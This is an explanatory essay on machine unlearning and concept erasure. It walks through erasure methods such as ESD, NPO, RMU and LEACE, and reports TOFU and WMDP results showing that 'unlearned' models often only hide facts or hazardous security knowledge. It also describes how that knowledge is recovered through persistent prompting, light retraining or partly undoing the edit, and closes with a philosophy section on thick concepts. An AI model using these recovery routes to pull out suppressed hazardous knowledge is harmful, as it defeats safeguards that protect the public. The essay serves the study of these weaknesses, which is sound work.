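# Can unlearning remove harms that lie in relations and context?

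## What unlearning removes and which harms it may miss

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that chosen data, knowledge or behaviour no longer shows in what the model does. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work addressed a legal need. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and a company that has already trained a model on those data needs a way to comply without discarding the model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), by Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, describes how researchers have since extended the term to toxic language, the Harry Potter books, artistic styles and knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon.

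Concept erasure is unlearning that targets a named concept, such as nudity or a painter's style, rather than particular training examples. It is most common in image generation. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as blocking the target concept while still producing good images of everything else.

All these targets are localizable, meaning that a name, a set of examples or a pattern inside the model can identify each one without reference to its context. Many harms are not localizable. Whether unlearning can remove them depends first on how it changes a model, and therefore on how a model produces its outputs.

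### From prompt to output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts a prompt's tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model's parameters, often billions of numbers, determine the results of this calculation, and training adjusts them gradually until the model predicts its training text well. A fact is not stored in one parameter the way a record is stored in a row of a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly find and delete a single piece of information from a model's parameters, and this limitation causes much of the field's difficulty.

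A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise. At each step it uses the current image, the prompt and the step number to estimate the noise in the image, then subtracts some of it. Many such steps produce the final picture. The prompt enters through cross-attention, which controls how much each token contributes to each region of the image (*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, 2025). Broad structure appears in the early steps and fine detail in the later ones, so the early steps largely determine whether a child and a glass of wine appear in the same scene. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in its erasure method.

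As either kind of model runs, each layer produces activations, a long list of numbers that changes with the input. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that stands for one identifiable piece of content. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the content is present. One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. Features can also be used to check unlearning. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) finds the features specific to one class of input, then uses them to steer a model that has supposedly unlearned that class. If the class comes back, the model still encoded it and had only masked it at the output.

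### Three goals under one name

An unlearning method usually starts with a forget set, which contains the examples it must remove, and a retain set, which contains examples on which the model's behaviour must stay the same. Researchers disagree about what counts as success, and two papers from 2026 argue that they should stop using one word for different aims.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, an argument about terminology, would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of training data. Suppose developers trained a model on a dataset D and must now remove a forget set F. The reference is a model that they retrain from scratch on D without F, and unlearning succeeds if its result is indistinguishable from that reference. Since training involves chance, the comparison is between probability distributions. In one widely used version, for every set S of possible models,

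Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures yield exactly the same distribution of models.

This standard is strict, but meeting it guarantees little about what the model can still do. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three still recognises the circles, because plenty of other circles remain in the data, but it now gets the star wrong. Bogen and colleagues describe a real case, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed images. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because it learned what he looks like from people's personal photographs.

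A second goal is to remove knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues call this "unlearning", and they call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining". In unlearning, the forget set is only a sample of a behaviour or concept, and the reference is a model retrained without any example of that behaviour or concept. The method therefore has to generalise to examples it never sees. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data, in which methods built for untraining failed catastrophically once the forget set held only some of the corrupted examples. They acknowledge that their definition applies only where removing some well-defined subset of the training data gives a meaningful reference. The ability to detect edges in an image has no such subset, since it may come from many different examples. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique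 of research on attacks and defences for language models, argue that even removing a topic can be hard to define through training data. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of bioweapons and keep virology has no particular data point whose influence defines the task.

The third goal is to suppress outputs, even if the parameters still contain the information. Bogen and colleagues find that most unlearning methods for generative AI do this. Yoon and colleagues sort the techniques by target. Some lower the probability of certain answers, while others scramble the model's internal activity on a topic, overwrite a fact, train the model to decline, or put a filter around it. Suppressed content often returns when someone paraphrases the question, asks it in another language, trains the model a little further, or even stores its parameters at lower numerical precision. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber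 Defense* (2026) therefore ranks results from suppression under ordinary prompts, through weakened internal knowledge, to the absence of any trace in outputs or internal activity.

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue that what remains inside a model mostly doesn't matter if it never appears in the outputs. They would rather have a model that trained on a person's data but is certified not to reveal it than one that never saw the data but may reveal the same facts anyway. Their definition requires a chosen test to accept the model's outputs on retained data with probability at least 1 − α and reject its outputs on forgotten data with probability at least β. It does not require comparison with a retrained model.

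Alkhatib and colleagues have a point about relational harms. An image of children drinking is harmful as an output, regardless of whose photographs the model was trained on. Retraining is also a poor standard when a model can produce unwanted content by combining other concepts. Nie and colleagues note that a model that has unlearned "Superman" may still draw him from "male", "blue tights" and "red cape". But Alkhatib and colleagues' approach requires someone to supply a test that accepts or rejects an output, and for some harms that test is hard to devise.

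### Harm from combination, context and intent

Harm from combination arises when parts that are harmless alone occur together. In the standard example, from Nie and colleagues, a diffusion model given the innocent words "kids", "drink" and "wine" may produce a picture of underage drinking. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, add the example of a syringe beside white powder, which suggests drug use. They count an image as a failure only if every requested element appears in it, so that a model too weak to draw the scene gets no credit for safety. Harm from combination also occurs in text. Bogen and colleagues observe that one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, although no single lesson is dangerous.

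When harm comes from context, the same content can be harmful or harmless depending on who receives it, where, or for what purpose. The best-developed account of this is the theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes privacy norms as rules about flows of information, with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives the example that many patients would not mind their doctor sharing their medical records with another doctor, but would mind the same records being sold to a marketing company. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) includes test cases in which a coworker knows about Jordan's health condition and only the person asking changes, from a consulting specialist to a relative, an employer, a stranger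 or a journalist.

Deleting the fact would keep it from both the employer and the specialist, but the problem to fix is the choice of recipient. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), language models played someone who holds private information and someone who wants it. The models told rightful recipients what they needed, but they also told people who were not entitled to know.

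Harm from intent depends on what the user means to do, which the request may not reveal. A question about how attackers get into a database through a badly written login form can come from a student, the administrator who has to repair the form, or a thief. Computer security is therefore a typical dual-use concept, meaning that knowledge of it serves both harmful and beneficial ends. Even a careful answer may supply the one piece of information an attacker lacked. Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning changes the model but does not control what people later do with its outputs.

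*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026), a benchmark for unlearning on dual-use concepts, covers all of this with one definition: a concept is harmful or benign depending on context, framing, intent and what accompanies it. That is convenient for collecting data, but it obscures where the evidence of harm is. With a harmful combination, the evidence is in the picture or the text, and a good enough inspection could find it. Evidence about context lies in facts about the recipient and the purpose, which a system may not have. The wording sometimes reveals intent, as one would expect of Kale and Harris's harmful prompts, which come from a dataset designed to draw out unsafe answers, but intent can also be completely hidden. If the thief and the student type the same sentence and the model knows nothing else about them, no change to its parameters will let it answer one and refuse the other.

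### Relational harms that are easy to describe

A harm can be precisely defined even when no single item is harmful by itself. Underage drinking, for example, is a relation between a person and a drink: someone below the legal age consumes alcohol. Ages are hard to judge in pictures, and the legal limit varies by country, but these are ordinary problems of measurement and law. A developer can still write the rule down, list variants such as boys with beer, and expect annotators to agree on most images.

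It is harder to say what makes an image degrading. A picture of a person on hands and knees may show a humiliation, a yoga class or a father playing with his toddler. More detail would settle many such cases, but perhaps not all. Philosophers disagree about whether a description without any evaluation in it can pick out exactly what falls under a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, such as "cruel", "lewd" or "degrading". Degradation also may not be a relation between separate, individually harmless parts, as underage drinking is.

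When Zhang and colleagues sorted their concept pairs into ten common risk categories, pairs that suggested religious defamation caused severe disputes over whether to label them hate, harassment or humiliation. They merged the overlapping categories and dropped abstract risks that an image could not reliably show. The disputes are weak evidence that "humiliating" is hard to describe, since they were about which label a harmful pair deserved. But dropping the abstract risks means that the benchmark leaves out some of the cases where description is most likely to fail. Rando and colleagues note that "harmful" itself has no formal definition and that researchers commonly ask another language model to judge it, a practice Rando and colleagues consider circular.

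Other boundaries are unclear only because nobody has drawn them yet. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to make a model forget how to help with bombs. The request doesn't specify whether the model should withhold only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry as well. Someone has to choose, and then it may be possible to describe the rule fully.

### A test in three parts

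A model can block the harmful case by refusing every request, so *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls for three measurements before anyone claims a removal: how much influence of the target remains, how well the model still performs, and how much has changed outside the target. It adds that a passing result applies only to the conditions tested. When the harm is relational, unlearning is most likely to accidentally damage the individual parts of the harmful case and the legitimate cases that closely resemble it, which common benchmarks seldom test. Kale and Harris object that forget and retain sets are usually unrelated collections of facts, so a model can score well even after losing a whole concept, including its good uses.

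It matters just as much whether a method works on cases it was not trained on. A developer could block "kids drink wine" by name, keep children and wine intact, and still have a model that draws boys with beer. The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried, including concept erasure, failed on new combinations. In the drinking example, an evaluator would train a method on some scenes of underage drinking and test it on others, while checking that the model can still draw children at a table, wine in a glass and adults with a drink. For the medical fact, the evaluator would change the recipient, and for the security question the evident purpose, where there is one, again checking that the harmless parts and uses remain intact.

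## How erasure methods find and remove their target

An erasure method specifies a target and changes the model where its designers expect to find it. Both choices limit what the method can remove. A method that starts from a name acts on whatever the model associates with that name, while one that starts from a list of questions and answers may change little beyond the list. Researchers designed nearly all standard methods for a single name, subject or set of facts.

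### Erasing a named concept from an image model

In 2023, Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method named after Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public parameters. The user supplies a short text c, such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity", but no pictures. Everything else the method needs comes from the model's response to that text.

At step t, a diffusion model can estimate the noise in an image x with a prompt, written ε(x, t, c), or without one, ε(x, t). The difference between the two estimates is the direction in which the words c pull the picture. Ordinary image generation exaggerates this difference so that the result follows the prompt more closely. ESD trains a copy of the model to do the reverse. When the prompt is c, the copy's estimate should match

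ε(x, t) − η · [ε(x, t, c) − ε(x, t)],

where both estimates come from the frozen original and η sets the strength. With η at zero, the copy would treat c as an empty prompt. With a positive η, it moves away from what c used to evoke. In each round of training the copy partly generates an image from c, the original estimates the noise in it twice, with and without c, and training nudges the copy's estimate towards the formula.

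Gandikota and colleagues wanted the new model to produce an image x with probability proportional to P(x) / P(c | x)^η, so that an image becomes less likely the more strongly it matches c. Taking logarithms and applying Bayes' rule turns this division into the subtraction in the formula above.

The user also chooses which parameters to train. Training only the cross-attention layers makes the effect depend on the wording of the prompt, which suits a target such as a painter's name. Training the other layers also weakens content that appears even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, and Gandikota and colleagues did this for nudity.

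Since c can be any text, a user could enter "kids drinking wine". The bracketed difference would then contain everything the phrase adds to a picture, including the children and the glass, and ESD has no term that protects them. COGFD, Nie and colleagues' method for combinations, is designed to protect such individual elements.

UCE, or Unified Concept Editing, followed from the same group in 2024 and needs no gradual training. It calculates new values for a few matrices in one step. The part of the generator that reads the prompt first turns each token into a vector. Cross-attention multiplies this vector by one matrix to help decide where in the picture the token acts, and by another to decide what it adds there. Let W be either matrix. The user lists phrases to erase, each with a replacement (for "Van Gogh", perhaps "art"), and phrases to protect. UCE then chooses the W that minimises

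Σ_erase ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_protect ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖².

Here c_i is the vector of a phrase to erase, c_i* the vector of its replacement, and c_j the vector of a protected phrase. A small erase sum means that the model now handles "Van Gogh" as it used to handle "art", and a small protect sum means that it handles the protected phrases as before. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so it has an exact solution:

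W = (Σ_erase W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_protect W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_erase c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_protect c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹.

If a single target's vector is perpendicular to every protected vector, both sums can reach zero. The more the vectors overlap, the greater the trade-off between the two aims.

UCE is based on the assumption that identifiable words in the prompt produce the target. The layers it doesn't edit keep whatever information they hold about how a Van Gogh looks, so a description that avoids his name may still produce his style, much as "blue tights" and "red cape" can still produce Superman.

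### Training a language model against listed answers

For a language model, a forget set often consists of questions x with answers y. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p(y | x). Gradient ascent, which Joel Jang and colleagues applied to unlearning in language models, raises this loss on the forget set:

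θ ← θ + λ · ∇[−log p(y | x)],

where θ stands for the parameters and λ for the size of the step. The trouble is that the loss has no upper limit. Cutting an answer's probability from 1/10 to 1/100 raises the loss exactly as much as cutting it from 1/100 to 1/1,000, so the updates keep pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. As Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, note, this can substantially degrade abilities the model was supposed to keep. Developers often add the ordinary loss on the retain set to limit the damage.

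Negative preference optimization, or NPO, has a built-in brake. It compares the current probability with p₀, the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, and minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β), with r = p(y | x) / p₀(y | x).

NPO's update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight, 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than at the start (r = 0.1), and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely (r = 0.01). As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for any r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

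NPO's brake depends on how far the probability has fallen, which can mislead. An answer that the model once gave with near certainty can become a hundred times less likely and remain its best guess. SimNPO, a simplified version, drops the frozen copy and looks at how probable the answer is now, averaged over its length |y| in tokens. It minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + e^γ · p(y | x)^(β/|y|)),

where γ is an optional margin that demands a lower probability. Another variant, AltPO, also rewards the model for plausible alternative answers, because models that only learn what to avoid tend to produce nonsense.

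None of these methods starts from a theory of where the model stores the fact. The gradient determines which parameters change, and the formulas cover only the listed answers. Any change that makes those answers improbable satisfies the formulas, whether the model has lost the fact or merely blocks it just before the output. The methods also don't ensure that differently worded questions will fail to elicit the same fact, which depends on chance or on the model's tendency to generalise.

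The forget and retain sets can also differ in who is asking. A developer could put the question about Jordan's health in the forget set when an employer asks it, and in the retain set when the consulting specialist does. The mathematics allows this, but it is less clear whether the model would learn the distinction or just memorise the examples.

### Disturbing activity on hazardous text

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) starts from a body of text rather than from answers. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so researchers can measure what a model knows without publishing the dangerous knowledge itself.

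The developer collects documents on the hazardous subject as a forget set and ordinary text as a retain set, then picks a layer of the model. Let h be the activations that the model under training produces at that layer for a given token, and h₀ the activations of the frozen original. Averaged over tokens, RMU minimises

‖h − k·u‖² on hazardous text, plus α · ‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text.

The vector u is a fixed random direction, k sets its length, and α sets the weight given to ordinary text. After training, any hazardous passage drives the activations towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive little usable information. Activations on ordinary text stay close to their original values. Training changes only a few layers, up to and including the chosen one.

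This works only if the model can already tell hazardous text from ordinary text by that layer. The model must also keep recognising the subject, because that recognition triggers the disturbance. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, describes the effect as flooding the model's internal activity with "junk" in hazardous contexts. For a dual-use concept such as computer security, a student's question and a thief's contain much the same text and would trigger the same disturbance.

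*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind ESD to language. Its method, ELM, uses the language model to estimate whether a text belongs to the unwanted concept. A small update to the parameters then lowers the probability of text it classifies as belonging to that concept. In principle, the target could be anything the model can recognise, including a harmful use of a harmless subject, but the experiments erased subjects, namely biosecurity, cybersecurity and literary material.

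### Removing what a linear reader could use

Nora Belrose and colleagues published LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) in 2023. It is unusual in this field because it comes with a theorem. LEACE edits a model's activations, and the user specifies the target by labeling each example, for instance by whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this line of work typically aimed to reduce bias. The method in that paper instead tries to remove knowledge of subjects such as Harry Potter or guns from the model's parameters.

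A linear reader predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear reader can do better than a constant guess if and only if every label has the same average activation. The "if" half follows from the fact that the usual measures of error are convex, so a linear reader's average error over the examples with a given label is at least its error at their average activation. If all labels share one average activation, the reader gives the same output there for every label, and always guessing that output does at least as well as the reader.

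LEACE makes the averages equal with the edit

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ),

where μ is the mean activation over all examples. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and without correlation. P then picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among all edits of this linear kind that achieve the goal, LEACE changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance.

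Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the activations average (0, 0) and need no rescaling. If sentences about men average (0.3, 0.4) and sentences about women average (−0.3, −0.4), the averages differ along the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (1, 2) has a component of 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 in that direction, and subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Removing every activation's component in that direction makes both groups average (0, 0).

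LEACE's guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear classifiers. Two groups can have equal averages and still differ in spread or shape, and the later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so they could use that difference. The theorem also takes the labels as given and holds for the distribution of examples that the user labelled. If a label depends on two things together, the groups it defines may have equal averages from the start, which leaves LEACE nothing to remove.

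### Results on fictional authors

If an erasure method already fails on plain facts, its failure on a scene of underage drinking may have nothing to do with relations. A fair judgement requires testing the same method, with the same kind of test, on content that someone can list.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, provides such content. Pratyush Maini and colleagues created it in 2024 with 200 invented authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each. The authors don't exist, so a model can only have learned the answers from this dataset. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all 4,000 pairs, then used six methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU change the model's parameters. The other two methods leave the parameters unchanged. ICUL adds examples to the prompt, including a false answer to the question, and SPUL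 adds a few learned vectors.

The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test. For each question, the evaluator calculates how probable some wrong answers are compared with a paraphrase of the right one. The test then compares these ratios with the ratios from a model trained only on the retain set. A score of 0.999 therefore means that the test found no sign of a difference between the two models, not that 99.9% of the facts are gone.

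| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Targeted tests that recovered facts (2 authors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |

With two authors, the test has only 40 questions and could miss a real difference. That can't fully explain the high scores, since AltPO did just as well with 400 questions. The methods that work through the prompt collapsed as the list of authors grew, although they still did fairly well on the measures their inventors had used. SPUL also damaged the model's other knowledge far more than the other methods did. It scored about 0.23 on a general measure of usefulness, compared with roughly 0.5 for the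 methods that change parameters.

Gupta and colleagues then asked the models the 40 questions about the two forgotten authors in eight deliberately persistent forms, and a separate language model judged how much of each correct answer the models revealed. The table's last column gives the results. Without unlearning, the rate was 87.5%, so NPO, the most resistant method, reduced it by less than 15 percentage points. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) summarises the finding as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

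The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A response counted as a recovery if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a low threshold. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the automated judge on seven. In the other three, the judge had accepted two plausible but wrong answers and missed one leak. The correlation between the judge's scores and word overlap with the correct answers was 0.924. That is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because a sentence that gives the wrong birthplace for the right author shares most of its words with the correct one.

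Some facts are also easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues' detailed example is an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose birthplace the SimNPO model correctly gave as Kuwait City. A model that had never encountered him might well give the same answer. The most useful comparison would be with a model trained without the two authors and given the same tests, which would show how much of the 70 or 80% comes from guessing. Even without that comparison, the results for the unprotected model show that unlearning made little difference under these tests.

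Recovery ranged from 45% to 95% and depended heavily on the form of the question. For all four methods, it was lowest when the model had to choose among listed answers. Even the most direct wording recovered 77.5 to 82.5%. This suggests that much of the gap is between the statistics behind forget quality and what the model writes when asked, and that clever prompting explains less of it than one might expect from the word "adversarial".

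Translating the questions, by contrast, recovered very little. Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions in seven other languages, without any special pressure, and found leaks in 2.95% of 1,116 responses. Leaks were most common in German, at 10% for every method, and there were none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The tests detected leaks only by word overlap, so if the reference answers stayed in English, they would have missed a correct answer in Arabic script. The zeros may therefore partly reflect the scoring.

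### Results on hazardous knowledge

TOFU's facts are new to the model and come from a small, artificial dataset. WMDP tests knowledge that a model picked up from many sources during its original training, which is closer to what developers want to remove. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models from which other researchers had already tried to remove the knowledge tested by the computer-security part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge.

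The usual test gives the model four options and records which letter it picks. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% on the 1,987 questions, about the level of chance. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

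The other nine models may still have the knowledge. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, undoing part of the internal change raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. If those percentages use the same measure as the count of 14, models that looked clean on both tests still held most of the answers.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how the hiding works, and their results closely fit the formulas. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a further method, TAR, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers and then gets suppressed near the output, 凤凰网 reports. This suppression is enough to satisfy a loss that depends only on the answer's final probability. In other models, text about computer security triggers a disturbance that corrupts the rest of the computation, as one would expect from a loss like RMU's. Shone and Dunlap liken this to a backdoor,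 a hidden trigger that switches a model's behaviour. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test belonged to this second group.

These findings give some reason to doubt good results based only on question-answering scores. Gandikota and colleagues report that models edited with ELM scored near random on the erased subjects and strongly resisted adversarial attacks. The resistance is more informative, because a model can score near random on a subject and still have knowledge of it.

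The problem was already known. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that retraining a model on some of its supposedly deleted facts restored its accuracy on other such facts to 88% of the earlier level. In 2023, Minh Pham and colleagues tested seven concept-erasure methods for image generators, including ESD, and recovered the erased concepts in every case without changing the models' parameters.

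### Why even a plain fact is hard to delete

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied how widely language models spread the recall of a single fact across their neurons, the individual units whose outputs the layers add together. According to 凤凰网, making a model get a fact wrong took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. Some neurons also help recall unrelated facts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output towards "John" both when a question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Switching that neuron off to weaken knowledge of hacking tools could also weaken an answer about the Bible.

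The neurons involved in a fact mostly stand for concepts related to it, so a researcher can interpret what they contribute. But partial removal has odd effects. When researchers disturbed the neurons behind the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer who fitted the remaining clues.

Some researchers avoid the search by choosing in advance where the model will store the target knowledge. During the original training, they let text on a dangerous subject update only a reserved set of parameters, then set those parameters to zero afterwards. They need to know the subject before training starts, and someone still has to label the text, though the method can tolerate some labeling errors.

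*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* judges current methods for existing models to be largely heuristic, with little understanding of when or why they work. It also finds that no standard benchmark tests a model against an attacker who knows which method the developer used, has full access to the parameters and adapts to what they find. TOFU and WMDP both use fixed questions. The November studies went further, but each used its own measures, so a method's results are hard to compare across them.

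Deleting a fact completely might not be enough if the model can infer it from related facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tested unlearning on facts from real encyclopedic datasets and found that such inferences can recover a fact that appears erased. Even related facts that the model held with low confidence could substantially undermine the removal. For example, a model that no longer stores a woman's home town may still store where she teaches and where her children go to school. Each of those facts may be harmless alone, but a developer who wants to keep the home town private has to deal with what they reveal together.

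## Whether thick concepts split into description and evaluation

Calling an act cruel or degrading condemns it, as calling it bad does, but gives a much better idea of what happened. Philosophers call "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" thin concepts, and cruelty, courage, selfishness and lewdness thick ones. Since the 1950s they have argued about whether a thick concept consists of a description and an evaluation that can be separated. If it does, someone could stop condemning cruelty and still recognise cruel acts as well as before.

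Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He described these concepts as both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". Whether someone is a coward depends on what they did, and the fact that the word applies often gives people a reason to act in some way. *Thick Evaluation* (Kirchin, 2017) traces Williams's interest partly to a seminar that Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch ran in Oxford in the late 1950s. They were arguing against R. M. Hare, who held that no statement of fact can by itself commit anyone to a value judgement.

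### Foot's argument about rudeness

Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, tested Hare's claim on the word "rude". The word expresses mild condemnation, so it counts as evaluative by Hare's own standard, but people can't apply it to whatever they like. In Foot's account, behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating lack of respect, as when a man pushes someone out of his way or keeps his hat on in another person's house. Suppose someone agrees that a piece of behaviour did this but denies that it was rude, and gives "walking slowly up to a front door" as an example of what would be. He is no longer talking about rudeness, so he hasn't expressed an unusual opinion about it. Foot concludes that anyone who accepts the description has to accept the verdict, so an evaluative conclusion can follow from a non-evaluative premise.

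Hare replied that arguments of this form prove too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, by Pekka Väyrynen, who is also a party to the debate, restates the reply with the word "lewd". If overt sexual displays are lewd by definition, and whatever is lewd is by definition bad in some way, then anyone who admits that such a display took place must think it bad in some way. But plenty of people can admit this and see nothing bad in the display without contradicting themselves. On Hare's view, they accept the description without adopting the attitude, and people can do the same with "rude".

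The parallel isn't exact. The description in the first step is too weak to establish lewdness, since a couple alone at home may make an overt sexual display to each other that even most prudish people wouldn't call lewd. Foot meant her description to be complete, but it may not be free of evaluation. A servant who looks a duke in the eye may offend him, and someone who thinks servants owe dukes no special deference could deny that the look showed any lack of respect. If deciding what shows a lack of respect means deciding how much respect people deserve, Foot's premise already contains a judgement of value.

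Foot allowed that a person might accept the description of an act but refuse to call it rude, because he rejects the whole practice of praising and blaming people over etiquette. She thought he would then have left the discussion, and that nobody who stays in it can choose for himself what counts as evidence of rudeness.

### The two-part analysis

Separabilists hold that thick concepts have distinct descriptive and evaluative parts. Hare and Simon Blackburn defended the simplest version, in which a thick concept is a descriptive condition plus an attitude. Blackburn imagines a society that sees nothing wrong with being fat until some slim teenagers start to say "fat" in a tone of disgust, which he writes as "fat↓". If the tone spreads, the word comes to express contempt, but it still applies to the same people, and anyone can drop the tone and keep the description. Kirchin takes Blackburn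 to conclude that, strictly speaking, there are no thick concepts, only descriptions that people combine with attitudes.

This view easily explains why the same word can praise one person and criticise another. "Frugal" is usually a compliment, but not for a host whose main job is hospitality. Blackburn also argues that critics of a thick concept need to separate its description from its evaluation. He thinks that men who call adult women "cute" are admiring an infantile, unthreatening manner, and that nobody could object to this admiration without first identifying the manner separately from the admiration. His opponents can agree that "cute" implies something about an unthreatening manner, and can criticise people for admiring it, without agreeing that the concept consists of that description plus an attitude.

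Kirchin warns against generalising from "fat", which had a clear descriptive meaning before anyone said it with a sneer. "Cruel" has no such neutral counterpart, so it makes a better test. On a two-part analysis, a cruel act might be one that causes deep suffering and is bad for doing so. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, quote two counterexamples from Hilary Putnam. Surgeons who operated before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but weren't normally cruel, so the analysis covers too much. It also covers too little, because someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain.

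Elstein and Hurka easily exclude the surgeons by adding a motive, so that a cruel person causes pain either because they want it for its own sake or because they are indifferent to it. This also excludes a falling rock, and it adds nothing evaluative. To include the case of the ruined talent, they replace "pain" with "evil", meaning anything bad for the victim. That works if losing the chance to develop a talent is bad for a person, but whether it is bad is a value judgement, so the part of the analysis that Hare and Blackburn wanted to be purely descriptive now contains an evaluation.

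A defender of the two-part analysis could replace the word "evil" with a list of harms, such as pain, wasted talent and humiliation. But it is hard to know what belongs on the list, since the harms may have little in common except that they are bad for people. Elstein and Hurka's version is also incomplete. A man who takes the last slice of cake and doesn't care that a colleague is disappointed causes something slightly bad, but he is selfish and hardly cruel. Requiring the harm to be serious would exclude him, but then someone has to judge which harms are serious.

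### The case against splitting

Williams saw no reason to expect that every thick concept has a neutral equivalent, a description that picks out the same things without evaluating them. He drew on John McDowell's argument that an outsider who can't make sense of a community's admiration for a virtue couldn't predict which new acts its members would say show it. This is a serious problem for Hare and Blackburn, because if the attitude has no effect on what a word applies to, a neutral description must determine that alone.

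Thick concepts could still have separate parts even if a description alone doesn't determine what a word applies to. The evaluation could help determine this and still be distinct from the description. Inseparabilists, who hold that thick concepts can't be divided into description and evaluation, therefore need a further argument.

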